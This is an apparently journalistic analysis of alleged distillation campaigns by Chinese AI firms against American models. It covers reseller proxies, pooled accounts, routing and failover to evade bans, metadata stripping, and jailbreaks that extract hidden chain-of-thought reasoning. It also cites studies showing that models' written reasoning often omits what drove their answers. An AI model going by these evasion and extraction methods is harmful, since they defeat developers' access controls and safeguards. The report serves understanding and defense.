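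A laboratory has more to lose than a programmer when a reseller substitutes a weaker model, because it would train its student model on the weaker model's answers. If the agencies' lists of teacher models come from the companies' internal records, as some of the odd names suggest, a few entries may be models that a reseller advertised but never supplied.

The last source of income is selling users' conversations. A station's server handles every question and answer in full, including long programming sessions in which a person has corrected the model's work. Chinese developers told Qian that cheap access merely attracts customers and that the real profit comes from selling these logs. When Qian wrote in May 2026, nobody had verified that stations were selling logs systematically, though collections of Claude's reasoning with no stated origin were circulating on Hugging Face, a site for sharing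 models and data.

For example, Anthropic reported in September that SenseTime had bought transcripts. Anthropic may have learned of the purchases from SenseTime's own requests, since SenseTime used Claude to write the software that processed the transcripts.

The evidence on MiniMax's motives is weaker. The reseller it secretly owns offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic infers from this that MiniMax runs it to harvest conversations. But people use transfer stations to get models they can't easily buy in China, so any reseller might leave out Chinese ones. The hidden ownership doesn't prove this motive either, because MiniMax would have had reason to hide it even if it only wanted to make money from resale.

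### Customers with no model to train

The best evidence about ordinary users comes from academic research. Zhang and colleagues searched the published code of papers from two major AI conferences held in 2024 and found 92 projects that called commercial language models, 21 of which used at least one shadow API. A wider search found 187 papers that used them, and peer-reviewed venues had accepted 116 of these. Most authors worked in places such as China where the official services are restricted. They left the reseller's address in public code, which suggests they saw little to hide.

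Qian also lists professors, students, hobbyists and employees of technology companies among the customers, and *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* adds startups that want a more reliable connection. Sellers operate fairly openly. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an office building in Beijing's Haidian district where, according to one occupant, six of about thirty tenants sell access to American models. A report summarized in IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) found that the market was still growing rapidly in October, a month after the advisory.

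Network traffic does not show how much of this business is distillation. Team Cymru examined seventeen relays that connected directly to Anthropic's API. Over eight days, the relays sent about 81 gigabytes and received 1.4, a ratio of 58 to 1. Markovic reports that the researchers thought this could fit large-scale automated querying, but they could not see the prompts or the answers. Coding agents would also send far more than they receive, whether the customer was fixing a bug or distilling, because they keep resending the conversation.

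### Signs of a false account

According to SecureWorld, the agencies tell developers to look for several accounts with similar registration and payment details, frequent switching between models, and reliance on aggregators. Shared payment details are a fair reason to look closer, although a small business that opens staff accounts on one company card would leave the same trace. Frequent switching is more ambiguous, because a distiller might do it to collect different abilities from different models, while an honest developer might do it to compare them. A reseller's account will switch constantly because one customer wants Opus and the next wants something cheaper, so frequent switching is a better sign of reselling than of distillation.

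Anthropic saw some of the same signs in the traffic it attributed to DeepSeek in February: shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing across accounts. It inferred that DeepSeek was spreading its requests among them to get more answers and avoid detection. Moonshot used several types of account and several access routes, which made its accounts harder to recognize as one operation.

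By September the disguises were more varied. Alibaba's first pool of accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which send traffic through home internet connections so it looks like a private person's. Anthropic banned that pool, and Alibaba quickly switched to another. Most of the accounts that carried Moonshot's relayed requests appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

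Anthropic's identity checks make new accounts more expensive, but people also sell ways to pass them. According to Qian, who relies partly on informal conversations, agents recruit people in poorer countries to complete the checks in person. Software can also fake the identity documents and the applicant's face.

Google has found hackers using similar methods. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a growing supply of proxy relays, account-pooling services and automated registration tools that give users anonymous access to premium models. One group that Google links to China, UNC6201, tried to use a public script that registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them. Another, UNC5673, which has targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia, pooled Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts with the older of the two programs that Team Cymru later found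 on most transfer stations.

This part of Google's report covers espionage and crime, not distillation. Its findings come from a company other than Anthropic and confirm that the tools exist and that China-linked groups use them, but they are not evidence against any of the six companies. If anything, they show that the market has another kind of customer besides students and startups.

### Who ordered the request?

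The operator of the 20,000-account network that Anthropic described in February mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, the ATLAS catalogue's entry for transfer stations, warns that mixed traffic can make malicious activity hard to detect. Mixed traffic also makes attribution hard, because knowing that an account belongs to a reseller does not identify the customer.

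A different part of Anthropic's September report describes an account used to write a grant application with Claude for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. The application was about an hour's work by one of them. Attributing the whole account to that scientist would have misidentified the source of nearly all its traffic.

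The text of a request may still help identify the customer, because the proxy has to pass the question on. If thousands of requests from different accounts contain the same unusual instruction, they probably come from the same customer. Metadata can also pass through the proxy. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It also compared network addresses, heard from other companies that had seen the same actors and, for MiniMax, checked the timing against the company's public product plans. Anthropic has not published the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the matches.

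These methods work best on careless customers. A laboratory that varies its prompts and strips out its metadata may never appear in the counts. Some providers offer "zero data retention", meaning they do not keep the text of requests, so investigators lose the most useful clue to who sent them. Anthropic found a platform for life scientists that reached Claude under such an arrangement, through American servers, from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to the platform, but the operator was back within days.

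Buying transcripts is even harder to trace. Ordinary users typed the prompts for ordinary purposes, and the laboratory itself sent nothing to Claude. Anthropic would see a reseller's normal business in its logs, but it could not see the later sale, after which the exchanges would become training data.

Alibaba shared some of its accounts with DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so counting every exchange in them as Alibaba's would inflate its total. Anthropic does not explain how it separated the customers' traffic. It may have sorted the traffic request by request, which the fixed prompt in Alibaba's requests would have made possible.

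Qian argues that the White House and Anthropic both misread this market by treating proxies as something a few laboratories had designed for distillation. That criticism fits the White House memorandum better than Anthropic's February post, which calls the proxies commercial services and mentions their other customers. The advisory, which came out after Qian's article, also describes a gray market and says the six companies used it. That claim is compatible with Qian's account, but the market's existence does little to show that the claim is true. The agencies still need evidence that ties particular requests to particular companies. A transfer station's billing records could provide some, since its operator has to know which customer to charge, though that customer is sometimes just another reseller.

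## Sharing subscriptions and routing requests centrally

Once a company has a supply of accounts, it has to divide its work among them, keep costs down and replace the accounts that providers close. Most of the practices that the agencies call novel are ways of doing these things. SecureWorld links only one of the six companies, StepFun, to any of these practices by name.

### StepFun's account pools

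The agencies single out StepFun for organizing its access around pools of employee accounts with "load-balanced sessions". Load balancing means sending each new piece of work to whichever account has room for it. If a hundred engineers share thirty accounts, for example, software connects each new coding session to an account with some allowance left, so an engineer may use one account in the morning and another after lunch.

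According to Paganini, StepFun did this to get past rate limits and increase its daily spending as the operation grew. A rate limit caps how much an account can use in a given period, so ten accounts allow ten times the usage of one.

The mention of daily spending is odd, because a subscriber pays a flat fee regardless of daily use. Spending that rises with use is more typical of API accounts, which are billed by the token. Providers commonly cap what a new API customer can spend and raise the cap as the customer builds up a payment record, so a company that needs many tokens quickly has a reason to open several accounts. Pooling them gets around the cap but doesn't make the tokens cheaper. StepFun may have had both subscriptions and API accounts.

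It is also unclear what the employees were doing. Engineers at an AI company want help with everyday programming, and the agencies say MiniMax's engineers used Claude Code for that. A pool of accounts would suit this work and the bulk collection of training data equally well. It could serve both purposes at once if StepFun saved its engineers' sessions and trained on them. The agencies say StepFun wanted coding and agentic abilities, which recorded coding sessions would demonstrate.

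Anthropic has not published anything about StepFun that could confirm the claim. In February, it reported the same practice at DeepSeek, writing that coordinated traffic across accounts suggested "load balancing". That report makes the claim about StepFun more believable, since a competitor in the same position seems to have found the same solution, but it is not evidence about StepFun itself.

### What a shared subscription saves

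A provider can set a subscription fee well below what the full allowance would cost through the API because many subscribers leave much of it unused. A group sharing one subscription uses the part that a single customer would have left.

Anthropic's largest individual plan, the top tier of Claude Max, cost $200 a month in 2025. Fortune (2026) gives the API price of Claude Fable in July 2026 as $50 per million output tokens, the tokens the model writes. The table assumes that the plan still costs $200, includes Fable and allows 20 million output tokens a month. The 20 million figure is invented, because Anthropic has described the allowance as a multiple of a cheaper plan's, not as a number of tokens. The table leaves out the tokens that customers send, for which API customers pay extra.

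| Who uses the plan | Output tokens a month | Cost through the API | Cost of the plan | Plan's cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One occasional user | 1 million | $50 | $200 | $200 |
| One full-time programmer | 4 million | $200 | $200 | $50 |
| Five programmers sharing | 20 million | $1,000 | $200 | $10 |

On these assumptions, sharing cuts the price by 80 percent. At $10 per million tokens, Fable would be cheaper than Moonshot's own Kimi K3, which Fortune lists at $15, but more than twice the price of Z.AI's GLM-5.2. StepFun's saving would have been different, since the agencies don't include Fable among the models they say it used.

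The saving can be much larger. When Anthropic announced weekly limits for subscribers in July 2025, it said that one user had consumed tens of thousands of dollars' worth of usage on a $200 plan. It also complained about customers who shared accounts or resold access. The weekly limits presumably made use on that scale impossible, but a heavy user still pays less with a subscription than through the API.

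Transfer stations split subscriptions too, and Lawfare puts their prices at 70 to 90 percent below the official ones. The 80 percent in the example falls within that range, but this proves little because the stations also cut costs in other ways.

NSA, CISA and FBI write that the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them "across teams of developers" to save money. The possible savings depend on the size of the campaigns. Even if every token were billed at Fable's output price, two billion tokens, the least that the agencies' "billions" can mean, would cost $100,000. A company that trains frontier models is unlikely to build an elaborate system to save part of that. At 190 billion tokens, the rough total implied by Anthropic's September counts, the maximum would be $9.5 million. The agencies' emphasis on cost therefore makes more sense if the campaigns used far more than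 two billion tokens.

### One interface, several providers

A company that uses both Claude and GPT, and buys each from more than one seller, soon has many accounts, prices and limits to track. It can manage them by putting one system between its staff and the outside services. The agencies call this centralized request routing infrastructure. An engineer sends the router a request naming the model she wants. The router picks the account and seller, and returns the answer in the same format whichever it picked.

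To choose well, the router needs the price and remaining quota of each route. Subscription quota costs nothing extra to use and normally expires, so a company that wants the lowest bill uses it up first, then switches to the cheapest route that charges by the token. The agencies call this systematic quota and cost optimization, and SecureWorld compares it to running a production system.

Suppose a job needs 30 million output tokens from Fable, and the company's shared plans have 12 million left for the month. The router uses those 12 million and buys the other 18 million through a cloud provider at $50 per million, for a total of $900. If Anthropic closes the shared accounts when the job has used only 6 million of their tokens, the router buys the remaining 24 million from the cloud provider, and the bill rises to $1,200. The company loses $300 and some subscriptions, but the job finishes,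 possibly without anyone on the staff noticing the ban.

This automatic switch is called failover. It works best between sellers of the same model, since a developer who wants Claude's way of solving a problem gains little from a GPT answer. The agencies say the companies used failover "between pathways during blocking attempts". Anthropic reported that Alibaba quickly moved to a new pool of accounts after a ban, which fits that description, although Alibaba's staff could have made the change by hand.

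The cheapest transfer station on the list may substitute a weaker model, so a distiller has to consider more than price. A programmer can often tell from the result that something is wrong, but a company collecting a million answers for training is less likely to notice because it will read very few of them.

The router is also the natural place to remove identifying metadata, since every request passes through it. Besides the prompt, a request may carry the name of the program that sent it, a user's ID or an internal project label. SecureWorld says the companies removed such details automatically "at the infrastructure layer". Automatic removal does not depend on every engineer remembering to do it.

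Some metadata can't be removed because the provider has to know which account to charge and which network address to send the answer to. A company that wants to hide its own account and address has to use a proxy or a false account. In the earlier campaigns, Anthropic could trace accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers, so DeepSeek seems to have had either no system for removing metadata at the time or one that missed some of it.

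### What each provider can still see

The table shows how each practice changes the traffic that reaches a provider such as Anthropic.

| Practice | Without it, the provider sees | With it, the provider sees |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling accounts | One account with very heavy use | Many accounts with lighter use |
| Using several providers | Most or all of the campaign | Only the requests for its own models |
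| Removing metadata | Labels and software details that connect the requests | Requests connected mainly by their wording and timing |
| Routing by price and quota | Traffic that follows the company's workload | Traffic that also changes with competitors' prices and limits |
| Failover | Interrupted work and attempts to restore access | Traffic that stops after a ban and resumes elsewhere |

The tactic in the failover row may mislead defenders the most. A provider that closes a group of accounts and sees the traffic stop could reasonably think it has ended the campaign, when the requests have only moved to a cloud platform or a reseller. The agencies recommend sharing information to connect such moves, which CyberInsider says could otherwise look like isolated abuse.

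Pooling can make individual accounts look ordinary. A million exchanges in a month, spread evenly over 500 accounts, come to about 67 a day for each, which a busy programmer with a coding agent could match. Accounts in the real campaigns were sometimes busier, averaging 850 exchanges each on Alibaba's busiest day.

One reason may be that hiding in this way costs money. In the subscription example, the five programmers pay $10 per million tokens only because they use up one plan's entire allowance, and an account that is always at its limit stands out. If they spread the same work over five plans, each account would look like one person's, but they would pay $1,000 instead of $200, as much as the API would cost. A company that makes each shared subscription look normal therefore gives up at least some of the savings. The agencies accordingly advise developers to compare an account's usage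 with what its subscription would normally support.

API accounts don't involve this trade-off, since ten lightly used accounts cost no more per token than one heavily used account. They may be the better choice for a company that cares more about staying hidden than about price, if it can open enough of them.

### Routing in ordinary businesses

Many companies route requests this way for legitimate reasons. DoorDash, the American delivery company, sends what its chief technology officer calls "lower-level work" in coding to the Chinese model Kimi because it is cheaper, Fortune reports. UK Investor Magazine's *Chinese AI* describes software developers and small businesses that use aggregators to send routine tasks to the cheapest suitable model. In one week in July, Chinese companies' models handled 57 percent of the tokens that American firms used on the aggregator OpenRouter.

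Failover is just as common, because AI services break down and businesses that depend on them need a substitute. Removing metadata can also be good practice. A hospital that sends notes to a language model should remove patients' names and other identifying labels. Even account sharing can be innocent, as when a small firm buys one subscription for several employees to save money. This usually breaks the provider's terms, but the firm isn't using the account to train a model.

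The agencies see the campaigns as organized, which may distinguish them from "opportunistic exploitation" but not from the work of a large, well-run customer, such as a bank with a good engineering department.

The main difference is permission. DoorDash's suppliers are willing to serve it, so if one stops answering, the likely cause is a fault, and sending the work elsewhere doesn't override anyone's decision. According to the agencies, Anthropic and OpenAI have refused to serve the six companies, and failover lets the companies continue despite the refusal. Removing metadata differs in a similar way. The hospital hides its patients from the model provider, which still knows that its customer is a hospital, while the six companies are accused of hiding who the customer is.

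Hiding the customer's identity is strong evidence of unauthorized access but much weaker evidence of distillation. A Chinese-owned software firm in Singapore might build the same router and hide its identity in the same way because it wants Claude to fix its code. Its central routing and cost control would look the same as a distiller's, so to show distillation the agencies need evidence of what a company asked for and what it did with the answers.

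### OpenAI's memo to Congress

On 12 February 2026, seven months before the advisory, OpenAI sent the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party a memo titled "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI". According to Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI wrote that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had tried to get around its restrictions by using third-party routers that masked where the requests came from. It also wrote that DeepSeek employees had developed code to obtain outputs from American models in "programmatic ways", and it complained about networks of unauthorized resellers.

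A third-party router is an outside service, like an aggregator or a transfer station. OpenAI's accusation therefore gives the agencies' account of concealed access support from a provider other than Anthropic. It is not evidence that DeepSeek had its own central router, although code that collects outputs automatically could be part of one. Every API customer also collects outputs with code, so the masking is the more serious part of the accusation.

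The memo's best-known phrase, "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines", refers to preparing training data, not to routing requests. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, relays OpenAI's explanation that distillers had moved beyond collecting answers and were also using its models to filter data and simulate feedback from human reviewers. In such a pipeline, one model might write practice problems, a second solve them and a third grade the solutions.

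A company running such a pipeline has good reason to route requests centrally even if it isn't trying to conceal anything. Writing practice problems is fairly easy, so a cheap model may do it well enough, while solving them may need the best model available. A single system can send each stage to a suitable model and track which answer belongs to which problem. The provider of the grading model would see only the grading, and might not recognize it as part of distillation.

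OpenAI also accused organisations other than DeepSeek. Mahmood quotes the memo as describing behaviour consistent with distillation by "several major Chinese LLM providers and some university research lab[s]", and adds that OpenAI had reported distillation attempts from Russia. He works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, and cites the memo to argue for a tougher government response. OpenAI had its own interest in that response, since it asked the government to work with industry on defences. It did not publish the account records behind its claims, so outsiders are no better able to check them than Anthropic's.

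### How anyone could know about the router

A provider can detect some of these practices from its own records, such as accounts that share a payment card and work in turns, or a new group of accounts that takes over when the provider bans an old one. But when a company switches from Claude to OpenAI because the price is better or its Claude quota has run out, Anthropic can see only that the company's requests stop for a while.

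The agencies must therefore have based their account of central routing and cost management on other evidence. They could have combined several providers' records and inferred the rest from how traffic moved between the providers. This would be difficult if the companies had removed the metadata that connects the requests, and the motive would remain uncertain because an outage can shift traffic in the same way as a price change. The agencies could also have had a source inside one of the companies or intercepted its communications.

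Alternatively, the engineers may have shown the system to an American provider themselves. Someone who uses Claude Code to build or repair a router has to let Claude read the code, and Anthropic may then be able to read it too. Anthropic may have learned of SenseTime's purchased transcripts this way, and OpenAI could have learned of the code that DeepSeek employees developed through a similar mistake.

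The router's log would be much better evidence than any of this. To control costs, the system has to record which model handled each request, through which account and at what price, and a well-organized company would probably also record which project the request was for. The log would then be a nearly complete record of a campaign that the router prevents any single provider from seeing in full.

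## Extracting the models' hidden reasoning

NSA, CISA and FBI list the extraction of chain-of-thought reasoning first among the companies' advanced tactics. American developers now withhold most of this reasoning, so a distiller who wants it has to get around that restriction, find a model that still shows its reasoning, or use another model to reconstruct what is missing.

### One problem, three responses

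Suppose a distiller asks the teacher model what a coat originally cost if a shop raised its price by 20 percent, later cut the new price by 20 percent, and ended up charging $72. The model's response might reach the distiller in any of three forms.

| Form | What the student model would train on |
|---|---|
| Answer only | $75. |
| Summary | The two changes leave 96 percent of the original price, so it was 72 ÷ 0.96 = $75. |
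| Full chain of thought | Up 20 percent and down 20 percent might cancel out, which would make it $72. Try it on $100: up to $120, then down $24 to $96. So they don't cancel, and the coat ends at 96 percent of its old price. 72 ÷ 0.96 = 75. Check: 75 goes up to 90, and 90 less 18 is 72. Yes, $75. |

As with the water tank, the student learns little from the bare answer beyond this one question, since many rules fit it, including "add three". The full chain of thought breaks the problem into steps the student can almost take already. Even a small model would probably predict "$120" after "Try it on $100: up to", so its weights need little adjustment.

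The student also learns to write out its own steps when it answers. A model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so writing down intermediate results lets it do more computation on a hard problem and build on what it has already worked out.

The summary gives the method but leaves out a step from the full version, in which the teacher model tests a tempting wrong answer on an easy number before going on. A student model that learns to make this kind of check can use it on problems that don't involve prices.

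Developers who distil their own models therefore usually train the student on the prompt, reasoning and answer together (*Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation*, 2026). The student can also pick up the teacher's wordiness. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026), researchers cut redundant stretches from reasoning traces, the written records of a model's working, and found that models learned more from fewer traces.

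### How many traces a student needs

DeepSeek gave the best-known demonstration in January 2025, when it released R1. It trained six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on the roughly 800,000 examples it had used to fine-tune R1, about 600,000 of which contained reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model then solved 72.6 percent of the problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard competition for school students. When DeepSeek trained the same starting model by reinforcement learning alone, without R1's traces, it solved only 47 percent. DeepSeek owned R1, so this distillation was authorized. It also showed R1's reasoning in full and allowed anyone to train on it.

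Far fewer examples can be enough. For *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) chose 1,000 problems for their quality, difficulty and variety, and collected reasoning traces for them from an experimental version of Google's Gemini. After training on these, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 15 of the 30 problems in the same competition, up from 8. The model had already been trained on a lot of mathematics, so the traces probably taught it to make better use of what it had learned. The same would apply to a Chinese laboratory that already had a good model of its own.

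These results suggest that even the smaller campaigns could matter. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February are 150 times the number of examples that Muennighoff and colleagues used, though far fewer than MiniMax's 13 million. Not all of DeepSeek's exchanges were for collecting reasoning, because it also had Claude grade answers and rewrite politically sensitive ones.

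Reasoning traces can also help a student model that has to act as well as answer. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), researchers trained models to carry out tasks on websites by having them copy a teacher's actions and reasoning, then repeated the training with less of the reasoning.

| Reasoning in the training data | Tasks the student completed |
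|---|---|
| Complete | 41.5% |
| None | 33.6% |
| Each passage cut to 500 characters | 31.0% |
| Each passage cut to 250 characters | 26.8% |

Training the student on reasoning that broke off partway was worse than training it on none, probably because the student learned to stop mid-thought too. The researchers also let the teacher think more, but its visible reasoning then became more like a summary, and the student trained on it completed only 24.4 percent of the tasks. They suspect that more of the teacher's thinking was hidden.

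Traces do not help with every task. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) describes tests on three sets of questions with student models of one to two billion parameters. Correct traces gave the best results on one set, deliberately incorrect traces on another, and answers without traces on the third. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), unedited traces worked better than answers alone on some tests and worse on others. Both studies used question answering, which often takes only a few steps. The gains seem to be larger and more reliable in competition mathematics, where an early mistake makes the later steps wrong too.

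### What American developers show their users

When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the model's reasoning and showed users a summary written by a model. The company cited competitive advantage and user experience. It also wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of bad intentions. This works only if the model writes freely, so OpenAI did not want to train it to keep its reasoning presentable.

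Anthropic and Google were more open at first. Anthropic displayed the raw reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, but when it released Claude 4 that May, it began using a smaller model to condense the longer passages. Google had shown Gemini's reasoning in its developer tool but replaced it with summaries the same month. Some developers complained because they had used the reasoning to find out why their prompts failed.

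Anthropic now gives distillation as a reason for summarizing its models' reasoning, saying that summaries make stolen transcripts less useful for training another model. Customers still pay for the tokens they can't see, so a distiller who collects ordinary responses from a reasoning model pays for the full chain of thought but gets only a summary of it, or just the final answer.

Some of the models on the agencies' lists never had this restriction. Claude 3.7, which the agencies name for both DeepSeek and Moonshot, showed its reasoning to any customer who turned the feature on. GPT-oss-20b, listed for Moonshot, runs on the user's own computer, where OpenAI can't hide the reasoning. That makes it a more sensible teacher than its small size suggests. A company could collect reasoning from either model without a jailbreak, although it would still need a false account or a reseller to reach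 Claude.

### The claims against each company

The companies' jailbreaks generally disguised a request for hidden reasoning as some other task, and most failed. Anthropic describes an unnamed laboratory that tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Claude's safeguards stopped the vast majority, but the laboratory built a larger campaign on the few that worked. A high refusal rate is therefore not much protection against an attacker who can keep trying.

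According to SecureWorld, the agencies accuse DeepSeek of prompting models to narrate their internal reasoning, even though the providers had restricted access to it. This is probably the technique Anthropic reported in February, in which DeepSeek gave Claude a finished response and had it write out the reasoning that might have led to it. By September, Anthropic was making the more serious accusation that DeepSeek was recovering Claude Opus's own hidden reasoning, which customers normally receive only in summary. It accused Moonshot of the same.

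None of this shows that DeepSeek built R1 on reasoning copied from American models. Before R1 came out, the obvious American models to copy reasoning from were OpenAI's o1, which hid its reasoning, and an experimental Gemini model, which showed it. Neither is on the agencies' list for DeepSeek. The list does include GPT-4o, which can reason step by step in its answers when asked, but much less well than o1. DeepSeek has denied that R1 learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning.

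**MiniMax.** The agencies write that MiniMax distilled chain-of-thought reasoning from Claude and Gemini models in late 2025 to improve M2. They do not say how, or which of the models supplied the reasoning, and the claim is supported only by their statement. Anthropic's February post lists agentic coding and tool use as MiniMax's targets and does not mention reasoning. The two descriptions are compatible, because a coding agent often explains its next step as it works, and MiniMax may have wanted those explanations.

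According to SecureWorld, the agencies say that Z.AI took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its models' chain-of-thought reasoning. If the average trace was 5,000 tokens, two billion tokens would hold 400,000 traces, two thirds of the number DeepSeek used for its small models. Anthropic supports the claim about Claude. It found that Z.AI extracted reasoning from Opus 4.8 over ten days while rotating through 273 fraudulent accounts, then sent the traces back to Claude for cleaning. OpenAI has published nothing comparable about GPT-5.5.

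**Alibaba.** The agencies' entry on Alibaba covers late 2025 and does not mention reasoning. Anthropic says that in a later campaign, operators affiliated with Alibaba sought the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and put the same instruction in every request to make Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. It says Alibaba then turned the transcripts into supervised fine-tuning data and used it to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

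Anthropic does not explain how it connected these transcripts to particular Qwen models. However, it also reports that Alibaba used Claude to help build its model-development systems, which may have let Anthropic see the training. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Anthropic's claims, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

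In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning instead of a summary. The prompts covered many kinds of task, and Google inferred that the senders wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google said its systems recognized the attack in real time and protected the reasoning, so the number of prompts may overstate what the senders obtained. Google did not say who was responsible, so the case supports the agencies' account of the tactic but not their accusations against the six companies.

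### Does the extracted reasoning match what the model did?

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines a trace as faithful when it reflects the information that the model relied on to reach its answer. A faithful trace can contain an error if the model relied on a mistake, and a trace that is correct at every step is still unfaithful if the model reached its answer in some other way.

A model's after-the-fact explanation of its answer often doesn't match how it computed that answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) traced the internal computation of a small Claude model as it added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, its explanation was the method children learn at school, adding the ones and carrying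 the 1. The model had presumably learned that explanation from human writing and had no access to its own computation.

The reasoning a model writes before it answers is not a full record either. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), another Anthropic team slipped hints about the answer into questions. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 percent. In a more extreme case, from *Project Ariadne* (2026), researchers altered an AI agent's reasoning about global warming so that it began by denying that humans were the cause, and the agent still gave almost exactly its original answer.

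The campaigns would therefore have produced traces of different quality. In the earlier campaign, DeepSeek collected Claude's guesses about how someone might have arrived at a given response. Alibaba got reasoning that Claude wrote before its visible answer, although Claude may already have worked the problem out in its hidden reasoning. Anthropic treats the text that DeepSeek and Moonshot recovered later as the hidden reasoning itself. It could check this by comparing that text with the originals, but it has not published a comparison.

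### Why invented reasoning can teach badly

A student model has no access to the teacher's internal computation, so whether a trace is faithful to that computation doesn't matter directly. The trace is useful if its steps would lead someone who doesn't know the answer to find it. Reasoning written with the answer already known often fails this test. For the coat problem, it might read, "The original price was $75, because 75 goes up to 90 and 90 less 18 is 72." Every statement is true, but a student that learns to reason this way will start its next problem by stating a number it has no way to find.

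Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the damage in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. They generated one set of traces from the questions alone and another with the correct answer or a reference solution supplied. According to *Stepwise-Querying* (2026), they used matching problems, kept only traces that passed the same correctness test, and trained the students the same way. Any difference between the students should therefore come from whether the answer or solution was supplied when the traces were generated.

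The students trained on answer-known traces did worse on a test of 500 mathematics problems. Where both students gave an answer, the gap was 9.5 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 21.1 for the 4-billion-parameter model. The smaller model also failed to finish 12.6 percent of the problems, compared with 1.8 percent for its counterpart. Although the answer-known traces were shorter, the students trained on them wrote longer responses. These students stated an answer within the first fifth of their reasoning in 48.7 percent of cases, compared with 36.5 percent for the other students. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) calls this kind of reasoning post-hoc rationalization and suggests that reducing it would improve distillation.

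If the result carries over to larger models, DeepSeek's earlier method was a poor substitute for real reasoning. But DeepSeek may have lost less than the students in the experiment. The finished responses it gave Claude could already have contained some working, which Claude would only have had to expand. DeepSeek could also have discarded traces that gave the answer away too early. And Lee and colleagues compared the traces with better ones, while a company that can't get the hidden reasoning has only bare answers as an alternative.

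Other experiments suggest that flawed traces can still be useful. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports on models trained with clean, checkable solutions to school mathematics problems. The training substantially improved their accuracy on problems unlike those in their training, but their own reasoning was not always sound. The share of correct answers that came with invalid reasoning rose from 0.5 percent on problems with 15 operations to 31.6 percent on problems with 23.

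A distiller can also repair some of the damage afterwards. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), researchers changed an equation in each of 6,913 worked solutions and carried the error through to a wrong final answer. They trained models on these corrupted solutions and found that reinforcement learning could then restore the models' reasoning. This is an option mainly in subjects such as mathematics and coding, where software can check the answers. Repairing a student model's legal reasoning this way would be harder.

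Summarized and rewritten traces lose only part of their value. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) tested a rewrite that keeps the information in a trace while making it harder to learn from. The researchers trained student models on public collections of about 17,000 and 114,000 examples, using either the original or rewritten traces. On the 2024 competition problems, the rewrite lowered a 32-billion-parameter student model's score from 54.2 to 46.9 percent. A company that could get only rewritten traces would probably still use them.

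Distillation may not need the teacher's own reasoning. A method called Trace Inversion trains a separate model to reconstruct detailed reasoning from a question, its answer and, where there is one, the provider's summary. In *TraceForge* (2026), students learned more from the reconstructed traces than from answers alone, and in some settings more than from the original traces, though the results for coding were weaker. *Beyond the Answer* reports a similar result from having students write their own traces and then refining them. Four different students did better with the refined traces than with either answers alone or the unrefined traces, on the task they trained for and on one of two others. One likely reason is that students learn more easily from reasoning written in their own style.

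The distiller reconstructs the hidden reasoning on its own computers. The provider would see only ordinary questions and answers, so it would not detect the reconstruction by searching for attempts to extract that reasoning.

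## Turning to new models soon after release

When an American developer releases a better model, a distiller can improve its training data by switching to that model. The agencies say that MiniMax redirected requests to a new Claude model within a day of its release, and that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, which came out five weeks before K3.

### MiniMax's one-day switch

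In February, Anthropic had described what is almost certainly the same MiniMax episode. It wrote that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic had detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so it could watch the change as it happened.

Anthropic named neither model. If MiniMax was training M2, which came out in late October 2025, the new Claude model was probably Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, both released in the month before. Opus 4.5, released in November, would fit if MiniMax was training M2.1, which came out in December. The agencies' list for MiniMax doesn't show which Claude model it was, because it omits Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 and gives "Claude Opus" without a version number.

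According to SecureWorld, the agencies take the speed as evidence that MiniMax was actively monitoring the provider and had its infrastructure ready. The inference about infrastructure is well supported, because moving that much traffic in a day requires working accounts, a stock of prompts and software that stores the answers. A company that had been sending 100,000 programming problems to an older Claude model, for example, could change the model name in its requests, send the same problems again and keep whichever answers pass more tests. Central routing makes this easier, since an engineer can change the name once for everybody.

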